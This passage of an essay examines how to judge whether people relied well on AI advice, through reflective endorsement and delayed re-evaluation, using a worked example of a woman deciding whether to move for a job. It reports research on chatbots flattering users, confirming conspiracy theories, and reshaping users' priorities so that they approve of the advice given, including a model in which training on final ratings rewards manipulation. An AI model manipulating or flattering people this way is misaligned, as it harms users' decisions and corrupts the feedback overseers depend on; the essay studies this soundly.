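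The match with values comes closest to reflective endorsement. It shows that information can help people choose what suits them, though if patients state their values after using an aid, the aid may have influenced those values too. The Dutch prostate cancer trial suggested that regret is a less helpful measure. A patient who would have been content with either treatment cannot show much benefit on a regret scale, however much he learned from the aid.

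People in these studies mostly got information before deciding, whereas in an informed re-decision a person gets it after making a first choice and may already feel committed to that choice. There is also no collection of randomised trials about moving to another city, so whoever writes Ana's material has to rely on much weaker evidence about what usually happens.

### When the answer depends on the framing

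Suppose Ana chooses to move when she reads about the job first, but to stay when she reads about her mother first. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a method for such cases. They separate the options from the conditions in which a person chooses, such as the order of presentation or the default. The analyst first discards choices made under conditions that make them unreliable, such as those made when the person misunderstood the options. Among the remaining choices, moving counts as better than staying only if Ana never chooses to stay when she could move. If these choices conflict, the method does not rank the two options.

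Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, uses an example to explain why Bernheim discards some choices. Norma likes apples more than pears, but she picks a red box that turns out to contain a pear, when the yellow one held an apple. Bernheim would defer to her preference for apples, which he calls a *direct* judgment because it concerns what she wants for its own sake. He would correct her choice of box, which is an *indirect* judgment about how to get what she wants.

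Sunstein objects that direct judgments are rare in practice, since people usually want even an apple for some further reason. Ana likewise wants the job for the salary and to find out whether she can do harder work. This is a serious difficulty for a theory that relies on direct judgments, but it is fairly helpful to an evaluator, because if most of Ana's decision consists of indirect judgments, better information can correct a large part of it. Sunstein also thinks that even an informed choice can make someone's life go worse, and that regulators may sometimes override it. Reflective endorsement allows neither, because it treats the person's own verdict as final.

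In Ana's case, the evaluator might discard a choice she made while she believed the wrong rents, or at two in the morning after a row with her manager. Neither order of reading seems unfair, so both choices would count, and the evaluator should not claim that she prefers moving. The evaluator should list the disqualifying conditions before seeing any answers. Otherwise, an evaluator who thinks people should be more adventurous could decide afterwards that reading about one's mother first is manipulative.

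### Three rounds with Ana

Suppose Ana has told the chatbot she will accept but has not yet signed the contract. The evaluator lists three options at the start: moving now, asking for a later start date, and staying. If the later start date did not appear until the first round, Ana might switch to it because it was new to her, not because she had learned anything. Before each choice, she also rates her confidence from 0 to 100.

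| Round | New material | Choice | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Move now | 80 |
| 1 | Working hours, correct rents, the firm's accounts, her sister's view of the coming year | Later start | 60 |
| 2 | The strongest cases for moving now and for staying | Later start | 70 |
| 3 | The same facts with her mother's situation first, and accounts from three people who moved and three who stayed | Later start | 75 |

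In the first round, the rents and the Saturdays bother Ana less than she expected. She changes her mind because her sister describes driving to their mother's house four evenings a week. Ana received several facts at once, so the evaluator asks her which one mattered. In a larger study, the evaluator could instead give different facts to randomly chosen groups.

The second round tests her new choice from both sides. Ana has to put the case for staying into her own words before she chooses, so that the evaluator can tell whether she has understood it. She does this well and still prefers the later start. The third round changes the order of the facts and adds the personal accounts. One person who stayed says she has wondered about the other job ever since, which makes Ana a little surer that she doesn't want to turn hers down altogether.

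The evaluator can reasonably stop once a choice has survived two consecutive rounds of new material and the person can state the best case against it. The evaluator should also set a maximum number of rounds in advance, perhaps three for a job in another city and one for a gym membership. As Rawls suggests, they should stop earlier if another round isn't worth the effort.

The maximum number of rounds matters because extra rounds make the rule easier to satisfy by luck. Someone who tossed a coin between two options every time would keep the same choice through two consecutive rounds in 3 out of 8 cases with a limit of three rounds, and in half of cases with a limit of four. One person's stable choice is therefore modest evidence, and the evaluator should give more weight to differences between randomised groups.

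Under the scoring described earlier, Ana does not endorse moving at once. She also does not count as having over-relied on the advice, because the option she now prefers is not the one she turned down. If she had still been switching after the last round, the evaluator should have recorded her choice as unresolved and asked whether any fact would settle it. She might have wanted to know whether the firm would agree to a September start, which she could find out with one phone call. If she could think of no such fact, her options may have been on a par.

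## Asking people again after they have acted

In a *delayed re-evaluation*, people judge a decision again weeks or months after acting on it. Six months after moving, Ana can judge her new life from experience rather than from a description. She knows what her Saturdays are like and how her sister sounds on the phone at the end of a bad week, which she could only guess in March. But she has also had six months to make friends, get used to the flat and explain to everyone why she went, and some of that would make almost any decision look right to her.

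### When to ask

How long to wait before asking people again depends on what their later answer is meant to show. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, asks whether to count the endorsement people give immediately or their reappraisal after new information or experience. Someone may be content with a choice on reflection and still regret it years or decades later. Nagaraj describes helping his father choose a car with a magazine's scoring tool. He thinks it was a good choice partly because the family would have chosen the same car again after living with it.

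Nagaraj is discussing a paper by Ludwig and colleagues. Under their definition, neither later events nor changed preferences undermine a decision. Nagaraj finds this too extreme, and Ludwig and colleagues don't fully follow it themselves. To show that people save too little, they cite a survey in which over half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier in life. Those respondents were judging with hindsight, and some may have been thinking of an illness they could not have foreseen at 40.

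A later verdict can be good evidence about a decision without being the standard for it. Suppose Ana says in October that working on Saturdays has worn her down. She could have learned how tiring it is by calling a future colleague in March, so her complaint counts against the decision. If the firm fails and she says she would never have joined had she known, that doesn't count against it. If she says she now cares less about promotion, the evaluator has learned something about Ana, but perhaps nothing about whether she chose well. If Ana only says "no" when asked whether she still endorses the decision, she could mean any of these things, so the evaluator has to ask for her reasons.

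The interval before asking again should start when the person acts, not when the conversation ends. Someone who asks a chatbot how to sleep better can try the advice that night and judge it in two weeks. Ana's new job may not begin until May, so a questionnaire in April would mostly measure how she feels about preparing to move. But if the evaluator waits three years, she will struggle to remember what she knew when she accepted, and a good deal of luck will have affected how things turned out.

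Asking on two dates is better than asking on one. Ana could give one verdict two months after she starts, while she still remembers her reasons, and another at six months, after the novelty has gone. Both would come before the firm collapses in the eighth month. The evaluator could not have foreseen the collapse, but asking twice makes it more likely that at least one verdict comes before some large stroke of luck. The evaluator should decide beforehand which date supplies the main result, as with the length of a wait.

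### What studies of AI advice have asked

The UK government's AI Security Institute has run a trial that comes fairly close to a delayed re-evaluation. In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

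In eight versions, the model discussed the person's chosen topic. These versions differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for specific actions, and whether the model could see the person's details and answers. In the ninth version, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone how they were and whether they had followed the advice.

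Of the people who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about a hobby. The control figure is high because the chatbot gave advice about hobbies too. Letting the model see personal details raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice on health (73.0%) more often than advice on careers (64.8%). They were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake, and over 60% followed advice that an AI grader had classed as high-stakes.

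Following the advice gave people no lasting advantage in well-being. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and similar matters into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02 on the combined scale, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

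In the follow-up, participants also answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The gap was nearly the same for personal advice (1.00 point) and advice about hobbies (0.98), which makes it weaker evidence that the personal advice helped. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people already ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or that some participants may have said what they thought the researchers expected. The wording of the question could also have produced much of the gap, because people who followed no advice had none to rate.

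The trial measured whether participants felt better, not how many endorsed what they did. But it shows that researchers can reach most participants again after a few weeks, and a similar trial could add a direct question about the decision. The control group would have to change to people who face a personal decision but get no advice on it, because people who chatted about gardening have no comparable decision to judge.

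Google DeepMind's five-day study, *Tailored to you*, includes a measure of regret that is easy to misread because it covers only regret about sharing personal information. Its 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot every day. Some used a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations, others used one that had a summary of a survey they had filled in, and the rest used one with no personal information. On the last day, they rated three statements: that sharing information about themselves with the AI was the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do it again.

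Neither personalised group differed significantly in reported regret from the group without personalisation. The differences were 0.13 standard deviations for the survey version and 0.08 for the memory version. The results section describes the measure as covering regret about sharing information or about "their decisions during the study", but none of the three statements mentions acting on advice. A participant who regretted ending a friendship on the chatbot's recommendation could therefore truthfully have reported no regret.

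The finding is limited even as a result about disclosure. Participants answered after the fifth conversation, with little time for second thoughts, and all of them had used a chatbot. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed smaller ones. The paper does mention reflective endorsement, but as a guide to designing systems that let people find and delete personal information they no longer want to have shared.

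Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* includes actual expressions of regret. The researchers used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that the AI might distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects. The researchers say this may reveal a weakness of training on short-term approval, but could also reflect a robust desire to defer.

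Some users sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, then came back to the conversation and wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs of such cases in 0.018% of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or instructions.

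A delayed re-evaluation should detect that reversal from approval to regret, but part of the reversal results from the method. The researchers used expressions of regret as one sign that people had acted against their values, and conversations selected partly because the user was upset will naturally have poor ratings.

When people had acted on false beliefs, the ratings did not fall in the same way. Some users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most of them said they still believed the theories and expressed no regret. They would probably have endorsed their actions if an evaluator had asked. A later judgment from someone who is still misinformed is worth very little, so the evaluator should correct the person's false beliefs before asking for it.

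The researchers could see regret only when someone expressed it in the same conversation, so they expect their figures to be too low. The 0.018% is therefore not an estimate of how many people regret following Claude's advice. A person who broke up with a partner in December and regretted it in April would not appear in the data. Anthropic also says in its summary that someone who sends a confrontational message as written may regret it later.

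### A coin toss as a model

Unlike any of these studies, Steven Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2021) compares people who made a major change with similar people who didn't. Visitors to a website picked a decision they were struggling with, such as whether to leave a job or end a relationship, and the site tossed a virtual coin. Heads meant making the change and tails meant keeping things as they were. Over a year, people tossed more than 20,000 coins. Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later, and asked some of their friends and relatives what had happened.

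People were free to ignore the coin, but those who got heads were much more likely to make the change. For important decisions, they were also happier six months later than those who got tails. The coin toss was unrelated to people's prospects, whereas people who manage to quit may have had better prospects to begin with, so comparing them with people who stayed could not have shown this effect. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about such changes.

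In a study of AI advice, the coin's place can go to the random draw that decides who discusses their recommendation with the chatbot. Suppose 60% of people who receive advice choose the recommended option, compared with 40% of those who receive none. Six months later, 74% of the advised group endorse their decision, compared with 70% of the unadvised. The four-point difference looks small. But if the advice affected endorsement only by changing what people chose, and moved nobody away from the recommended option, all of it comes from the 20 people in every 100 whose choice the advice changed. For them, endorsement rose by

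(0.74 − 0.70) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20,

or 20 percentage points.

The division also magnifies the uncertainty. With 400 people in each group, the standard error of the four-point difference is about 3.2 points, so the standard error of the 20-point estimate is about 16. The true figure could be well below zero or above 50. The calculation also assumes that advice doesn't affect endorsement among people whose choice it doesn't change. This is doubtful, because a woman who would have moved anyway may approve of the move more if a chatbot gave her good arguments for it.

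Levitt's participants were also unusual, since they had chosen to take part and were undecided enough to consult a coin. Someone who is 95% sure of staying might not be happier for leaving. Levitt also mainly measured happiness, which is not the same as endorsement. But the coin toss has a great advantage for studying later verdicts. If people come to like whatever they do, approval rises among both those who changed and those who stayed. Much of this effect cancels out when the evaluator compares the two groups, unless it is stronger for one option than for the other.

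### Why later approval can mislead

The collapse of Ana's firm shouldn't affect her verdict, but it probably would. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this *outcome bias* in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition. Undergraduates read everything the physician knew, then learned either that the operation succeeded or that the man died. They rated the physician's thinking higher when the man lived. When asked, students thought outcomes should not affect such ratings, but the outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

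Asking Ana to go by what she knew in March will therefore be of limited help. It is better to ask for her verdict after she has acted but before the main uncertainty is resolved. An evaluator can also measure the bias by comparing people who took similar risks for similar reasons. Suppose 80% of those whose new employer survived endorse their decision, compared with 55% of those whose employer failed. Luck probably explains most of that gap, so the evaluator should rely on verdicts given before the outcome was known.

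Random assignment should give the advised and unadvised groups equally good luck with any given risk, but the advice may lead people to take more risks. In a boom, a chatbot that told everyone to join startups would receive a lot of undeserved approval. The evaluator should therefore record how risky each option looked when people made their choice.

People also come to accept things they can't change. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students print two of their own pictures and give one up. Some could swap the picture they kept for the other one over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. Those who could not swap later liked their picture more. Students did not foresee this, and most preferred to be able to swap.

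By this logic, Ana may be more content if she has resigned and given up her flat than if her old employer is holding her job open for a year, because then she could reconsider every time she had a dull weekend. A chatbot that pushed people into irreversible decisions might therefore get higher approval than one that suggested a trial month, even though the trial month is often better advice. The same effect might explain some of Levitt's result, since quitting a job is usually harder to undo than staying in it.

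To guard against this, the evaluator should classify how reversible each option is before anyone chooses, and compare people whose choices were about equally reversible. The evaluator can also ask people for a verdict shortly before their chance to go back expires and again shortly afterwards. If approval jumps between the two and nothing else has changed, the most likely reason is that they can no longer go back.

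Even choosing something can make people like it more. Psychologists have long observed that people rate an option higher after picking it, but those people may have slightly preferred it all along, and their first ratings may have been too rough to show it. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan ruled out this explanation by having participants rate holiday destinations and then choose one without being able to tell which it was. Their earlier preferences could not have guided them, yet they rated the destination higher once they learned they had picked it. The rating did not rise when a computer made the choice.

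Rating holidays is very different from changing career, but the same mechanism would apply to Ana's move. To guard against it, a study can have people in both the advised and unadvised groups rate both options before they choose and again at the follow-up. People who receive no advice also make a choice, so their ratings of the option they chose should rise too. If ratings of the chosen options rise by 12 points in both groups, the rise is not evidence in favour of the advice.

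The computer result suggests that someone who hands a decision to a chatbot may not get the usual rise in approval, because she may feel that she never really chose. Nagaraj points out that people tend to value outcomes more, and regret them less, when they own the decision process. Advice could therefore lower later approval without making any decision worse. The evaluator should ask people how much the decision felt like their own, and report results separately for those who say it hardly did.

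The reasons people give later are no more reliable than their ratings. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive (*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 2005). On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a detail that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

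Ana will remember that she moved, but she could easily forget that she first leaned towards staying, or that in March the salary attracted her rather than the chance to do harder work. If she judges the decision by reasons she has since made up, she isn't judging the decision she actually made. The evaluator should ask her to recall her initial lean and her reasons, then show her the record from March, and only then ask whether she endorses the move. If her memory differs from the record, the evaluator should let her say whether the difference matters to her.

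### People who don't answer

If Ana's move goes badly, she may not answer the follow-up questionnaire. *Selective drop-out* of this kind makes decisions look better than they were, though it could also make them look worse, if satisfied people are too busy to reply and unhappy people want to complain.

Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, partly by paying a higher hourly rate for the second session than for the first. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session of *Tailored to you*, 9.75% did not finish all five, and the analysis excludes them. Neither study found that drop-out differed between its groups. That is reassuring for comparisons between groups, but the people who left may still have felt differently from those who stayed. If the unhappiest tenth of every group left, the drop-out rates would be equal, but every group would seem more satisfied than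 it really was.

As with the "unsure" answers, the evaluator can calculate how much the missing answers could change the endorsement rate. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 2,190 of the 2,302 participants in the analysis completed both sessions. If 80% of those 2,190 had said they endorsed their decision, the rate among all 2,302 would be between 76%, if all 112 missing people would have said no, and 81%, if all would have said yes. For a year-long follow-up that loses 30% of its participants, the same calculation gives a range from 56% to 86%, which is too wide to be much use.

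Besides paying people properly, an evaluator can text a single question to those who don't reply. The evaluator can also ask participants at the start to name a friend who could report what happened, as Levitt did. A friend can report that Ana has moved back, but not whether she endorses her decision to leave.

### When the person's values have changed

Suppose Ana avoids all these errors, but after a year she cares much less about her mother's approval and much more about her work. She endorses the move wholeheartedly, though in March, with the same facts, she would have turned the job down. An evaluator has to decide whether the later Ana has any authority over the earlier one.

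We have decent reasons to side with the later Ana. She has to live with the decision, and she knows what the life is like, whereas the earlier Ana was guessing. If she reached her new priorities through experience and good thinking, it seems odd to hold her to the old ones, just as we don't usually tell a contented doctor that she chose badly because she wanted to be a singer at 18.

But the choice may have produced the values that now lead her to approve of it. Elizabeth Harman examines this problem in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). In one of her cases, a 14-year-old is deciding whether to conceive a child now or wait until she is older. If she has the child now, she will love it and reasonably be glad she had it. It doesn't follow that she should have a child at 14. She will be glad because she loves a particular person who would not otherwise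 exist, and that later love gives her no reason to conceive before there is anyone to love.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a choice that may change a person's values as something like a group decision among their past, present and future selves. His opening example is Aneri, who is deciding whether to train as a police officer or a conservation officer and expects either job to change what she values. Pettigrew holds that a person should choose by a weighted average of the values that each self assigns to the options, so that neither the self who chooses nor the self who lives with the choice decides alone.

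A small example with invented figures shows how this could work for Ana. It uses two times, March and a year later.

| | Value of moving | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Ana in March | 40 | 60 |
| Ana a year later, if she moves | 80 | 30 |
| Ana a year later, if she stays | 40 | 70 |

If she moves, her later self will prefer having moved, and if she stays, her later self will prefer having stayed. A delayed re-evaluation would record endorsement either way. Let *w* be the weight given to Ana in March, with the rest going to the later self who would exist under each option. Then

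moving = 40*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 40*w*,

staying = 60*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 − 10*w*.

Moving scores higher only if *w* is less than one third. If the two selves count equally, staying scores 65 and moving scores 60, even though Ana would have been delighted with her choice if she had moved.

The method gives a definite answer where later endorsement gives none, but an evaluator will rarely have the inputs it needs. Somebody has to choose the weights, and Pettigrew's considerations, including how closely a future self is connected to the present one and what past selves have sacrificed for a project, do not produce a single number for Ana. The 80 and the 60 also have to be on the same scale, and Villiger doubts that anyone can make that comparison. Finally, a researcher can interview only one of the two later Anas.

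Pettigrew's main idea is still useful without the numbers. A later self has some authority because the decision is partly about her life, but her approval does not cancel the objections of the self who made the choice. Deferring entirely to the later self would also reward any adviser whose advice changed people enough to make them grateful for it, and an AI could change them that much during the conversation.

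The evaluator should ask people before the advice how much they care about career, family, money, free time and so on, and ask again at the follow-up. If the answers have barely changed, the later verdict is reasonable evidence of what the earlier self would have thought. If they have changed a lot, the evaluator can show the person her old answers and ask for two verdicts, one by her earlier priorities and one by her present ones. The first will be rough, because people are not very good at thinking with values they have given up. But if 150 of 200 people endorse their decision by their present values and only 110 do so by their earlier ones, the evaluator should publish both figures, 75% and 55%. Publishing only the 75% would hide the fact that at least 40 people approve of their decision only because their values have changed.

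## When the AI shapes the reflection that judges it

One evening's conversation can change what Ana cares about, just as a year in a new city can. Suppose the chatbot keeps describing her weekly dinners with her mother as a way of hiding from life. Ana has never thought of them that way, but by the end of the conversation she does. Six months later she says that moving was right because she finally stopped hiding. Her approval is sincere and carefully considered, but she is judging the chatbot's advice by an idea that came from the chatbot.

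This is the most serious objection to reflective endorsement. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A person relied on advice appropriately if their judging self would endorse the resulting decision after informed reflection.
2. The judging self's verdict depends on that self's evidence, priorities and account of their own life.
3. An AI that advises someone can alter that evidence, those priorities and that account.
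4. An AI can therefore produce endorsement of whatever it advised.
5. If people would endorse whatever the AI advised, their endorsement does not separate good reliance from bad.

Step 1 restates the standard, and step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 is more plausible for some of the items on its list than for others. An evaluator can largely repair Ana's evidence by correcting the rents and telling her what the chatbot left out. Nobody can correct her priorities in the same way, because no fact settles how much a weekly dinner should count. In her account of her life, whether she turned down invitations in order to see her mother is a question of fact, but whether that was hiding is partly a matter of interpretation. In the experiment with swapped photographs, people defended choices they had never made, so people can probably also adopt someone else's explanation of a choice they did make.

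Step 4 goes well beyond step 3. A chatbot that told Ana to join the army might change her priorities a little and still leave her appalled by the idea. It could make her endorse *whatever* it advised only if its influence were strong, worked in any direction, and lasted until someone asked for her verdict.

But the objection doesn't need anything so extreme. Suppose half of a group received advice that suited the priorities they held before the conversation, and the other half received advice that did not. Without any influence on their reflection, 90% of those with suitable advice would endorse following it, compared with 30% of the others. Learning that someone endorses their decision then raises the probability that the advice suited them from 50% to

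0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75%.

If the chatbot's influence raises endorsement of unsuitable advice from 30% to 60%, the probability that endorsed advice is suitable falls to 0.90/1.50 = 60%. If endorsement of unsuitable advice rises to 90%, the probability is 50%, and the evaluator learns nothing from asking people. Endorsement can therefore lose much of its value as evidence long before an AI can make people approve of anything.

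This calculation treats the chatbot's influence as a measurement error, as if it had distorted Ana's proper verdict. The objection goes deeper if the chatbot actually changed her priorities, because she would then endorse the move. The standard depends on what she would endorse, so even a perfect measurement would find that she relied on the advice appropriately. To avoid this result, an evaluator has to change the definition to say which priorities count.

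### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Economists and lawyers faced this problem before people asked chatbots for career advice. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend policies that steer people's choices without forbidding any option, if the policies make people "better off, as judged by themselves". The last four words are meant to stop officials from imposing their own tastes.

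Sunstein examined when this criterion gives an answer in a 2018 article that takes the phrase as its title. It works well when people already know what they want and need help getting it, as drivers do with satellite navigation, or when they want help with self-control. But it does not identify a single best policy when people would be content with whichever they got, or when the policy itself creates the preference that later approves of it. For such cases, Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people usually pick when they have to make an active choice. Both approaches require the official to have evidence besides the approval of the people the policy steered.

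L. A. Paul and Sunstein develop the problem in *"As Judged by Themselves"* (2019), which connects it to Paul's work on transformative experience. If a policy changes someone's values, it is unclear whether "themselves" refers to the person before or after the change. In parenthood, the child changes the parent, whereas here whoever designs the choice also helps to shape the person who will judge it.

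A chatbot makes this harder than a pension form does. Every employee sees the same form, but a chatbot can respond to what Ana says and try another description of her life if she dislikes the first. Companies may also train chatbots on users' approval, so the kind of approval they reward matters a great deal.

### Rewarding approval after the fact

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a fixed *reward function*, which scores what the system does. In this model, the function depends on a variable θ, which stands for anything that affects how a person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same action may score badly under a person's old θ and well under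 the new one.

Their main example is Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still objects to it, and each later one scores +100. If the developer adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, converting him produces a positive total from the third exposure. If the developer uses only his final view, the score is positive after one exposure.

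Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring an AI system when preferences can change.

| Scoring rule | Whose priorities count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
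| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their priorities |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic | The person's right now, ignoring the future | Makes the AI less capable and still rewards some influence, such as clickbait |
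| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

A delayed re-evaluation that counts only the later self's verdict uses the final rule, which Carroll and colleagues describe as "carte blanche" for influence. They think standard chatbot training on human feedback also resembles this rule, because people rate an answer after reading it. A flattering answer, or one whose weaknesses are hidden, may then score higher than an honest one.

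An example with invented numbers shows how the final rule would work for Ana. The chatbot can either set out the facts plainly, in which case she stays and her priorities don't change, or recast her life as a story about hiding, in which case she moves. Each number is the rating, out of 100, that she would give an outcome under one set of priorities.

| | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| By her priorities before the conversation | 70 | 40 |
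| By her priorities if the recasting works | 30 | 90 |

Plain advice earns a final rating of 70. Recasting earns 90 if it works. If it fails, Ana still moves under pressure but keeps her old priorities, so it earns 40. With a probability *p* that it works, the average rating for recasting is

90*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 50*p*,

which is higher than 70 whenever *p* is above 0.6. A company that trained its chatbot on users' final ratings would therefore favour recasting if it worked on more than 60% of people like Ana. Nobody at the company would have to intend this. By the priorities Ana brought to the conversation, recasting scores 40 however often it works.

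### Why one constraint is not enough

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, include reflective endorsement in a model of this kind, but they don't ask the AI to maximise it. The AI maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several limits, and one of these is a limit on later dissatisfaction:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

Here τ is the whole course of events, including the AI's actions and the person's changing beliefs and preferences. θ_T is the person's preference state at the final time T. D_refl is high if the person, judging from θ_T, would prefer a readily available alternative to what happened, and ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow.

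Using a limit removes the incentive to turn mild approval into delight, but it does not protect Ana in the example. After plain advice, she has stayed and prefers staying (70 against 40). After successful recasting, she has moved and prefers moving (90 against 30). She would not change anything in either case, so D_refl is zero and both kinds of advice pass even the strictest limit. Only failed recasting produces dissatisfaction, since Ana has then moved but would rather have stayed, so a designer who used only this constraint would miss successful manipulation.

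Kanwal and Tran add four other constraints to deal with failures such as manipulation and distorted beliefs. *Bounded influence* limits how far and how quickly the AI may shift someone's preferences from the course they would otherwise have taken. In the example, Ana goes from preferring staying by 30 points to preferring moving by 60, a shift of 90 points, so a limit of 20 would rule out the recasting. *Epistemic integrity* requires that errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences do not grow on average. It would catch the wrong rents but perhaps not the story about hiding, which contains no clear factual error.

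*Inner coherence* limits conflict between layers of preference, such as immediate wants, practical goals and deeper values. It would count against advice that got Ana an interesting job but made her feel like a bad sister. Finally, *empowerment under uncertainty* requires the AI to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. For Ana, that would probably favour a later start date or a trial month.

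These constraints are sensible, but Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure a shift in preferences, how large a shift to allow and what to compare it with. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention could protect preferences that should change, such as those of a person with an addiction.

The last rule in the table of scoring rules, *unambiguous desirability*, does not require choosing between the earlier and the later Ana. Under this rule, Carroll and colleagues accept an AI's behaviour only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of priorities the person could come to have. If Ana would stay without the chatbot, recasting fails because moving rates only 40 by her original priorities, while staying rates 70. But suppose she rates a later start date at 75 by her original priorities and 60 by the recast ones. Both ratings exceed those for staying (70 and 30),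 so the chatbot may recommend it. In many other cases nothing beats inaction by every set of priorities, and a chatbot that followed the rule strictly would have to keep quiet.

### Flattery and people's view of themselves

The models show what could happen if an AI can change the person who judges it. Research on *sycophancy*, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users, gives some idea of how easily that happens. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared people who got advice about a conflict from a flattering chatbot with people who got it from a non-flattering one. The flattered group became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

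An exploratory analysis suggests how this happens. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's point of view. After such a conversation, someone may reflect hard, but mostly on their own side of the story. Ana would be in the same position if the chatbot discussed her talents for an hour and never asked about her sister.

Telling people about the flattery seems to help very little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real dispute of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label during the conversation, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they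 were wrong, and a fourth group's added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and made it seem less objective. But the warnings did not significantly reduce people's belief that they were in the right (differences of 0.08 and 0.09) or increase their willingness to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues offer one possible explanation for this, which is that people still felt just as understood by the chatbot.

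The trial does not quite rule out a worthwhile effect of the warnings on people's belief that they were right. Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand that a reduction of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and the 95% intervals for the two warnings allow reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20. Every group talked to a flattering chatbot, so the trial measures the effect of the labels, while the evidence on the effect of flattery comes from the earlier research. Both sets of results concern people's views soon after the conversation, and some participants may have reconsidered the following week.

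Evaluators have reason to worry that Ana could know a chatbot flatters people, trust it less as a result, and still keep the opinion of herself that it gave her.

### Influence that ratings don't show

People's opinions of an AI can also stay the same while their decisions change. *Annie, Are You Okay?* is useful here because its 240 participants, all American investors, faced a choice with several defensible answers. They ranked three similar stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of what the participant thought, and used each ranking equally often.

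For half of the participants, the AI fitted its arguments to their age, income, job, values and other details. It used the same evidence about the stocks for everyone. Of the participants who got tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking, by an average of 1.48 points compared with 0.98, on a scale where two rankings can be at most 4 points apart.

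Yet the two halves did not differ detectably on any of seven ratings of the AI, including its quality, correctness and trustworthiness. People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, even though they thought its advice was less correct. A company that looked only at these ratings would not have known that tailoring had changed anyone's decision.

Participants did notice the tailoring, however. They rated it 5.57 out of 7 when it was present and 3.39 when it was absent, and those who got tailored arguments said the AI had influenced them more. An evaluator can therefore learn something by asking people how much an AI influenced them, even if asking whether they liked it doesn't help.

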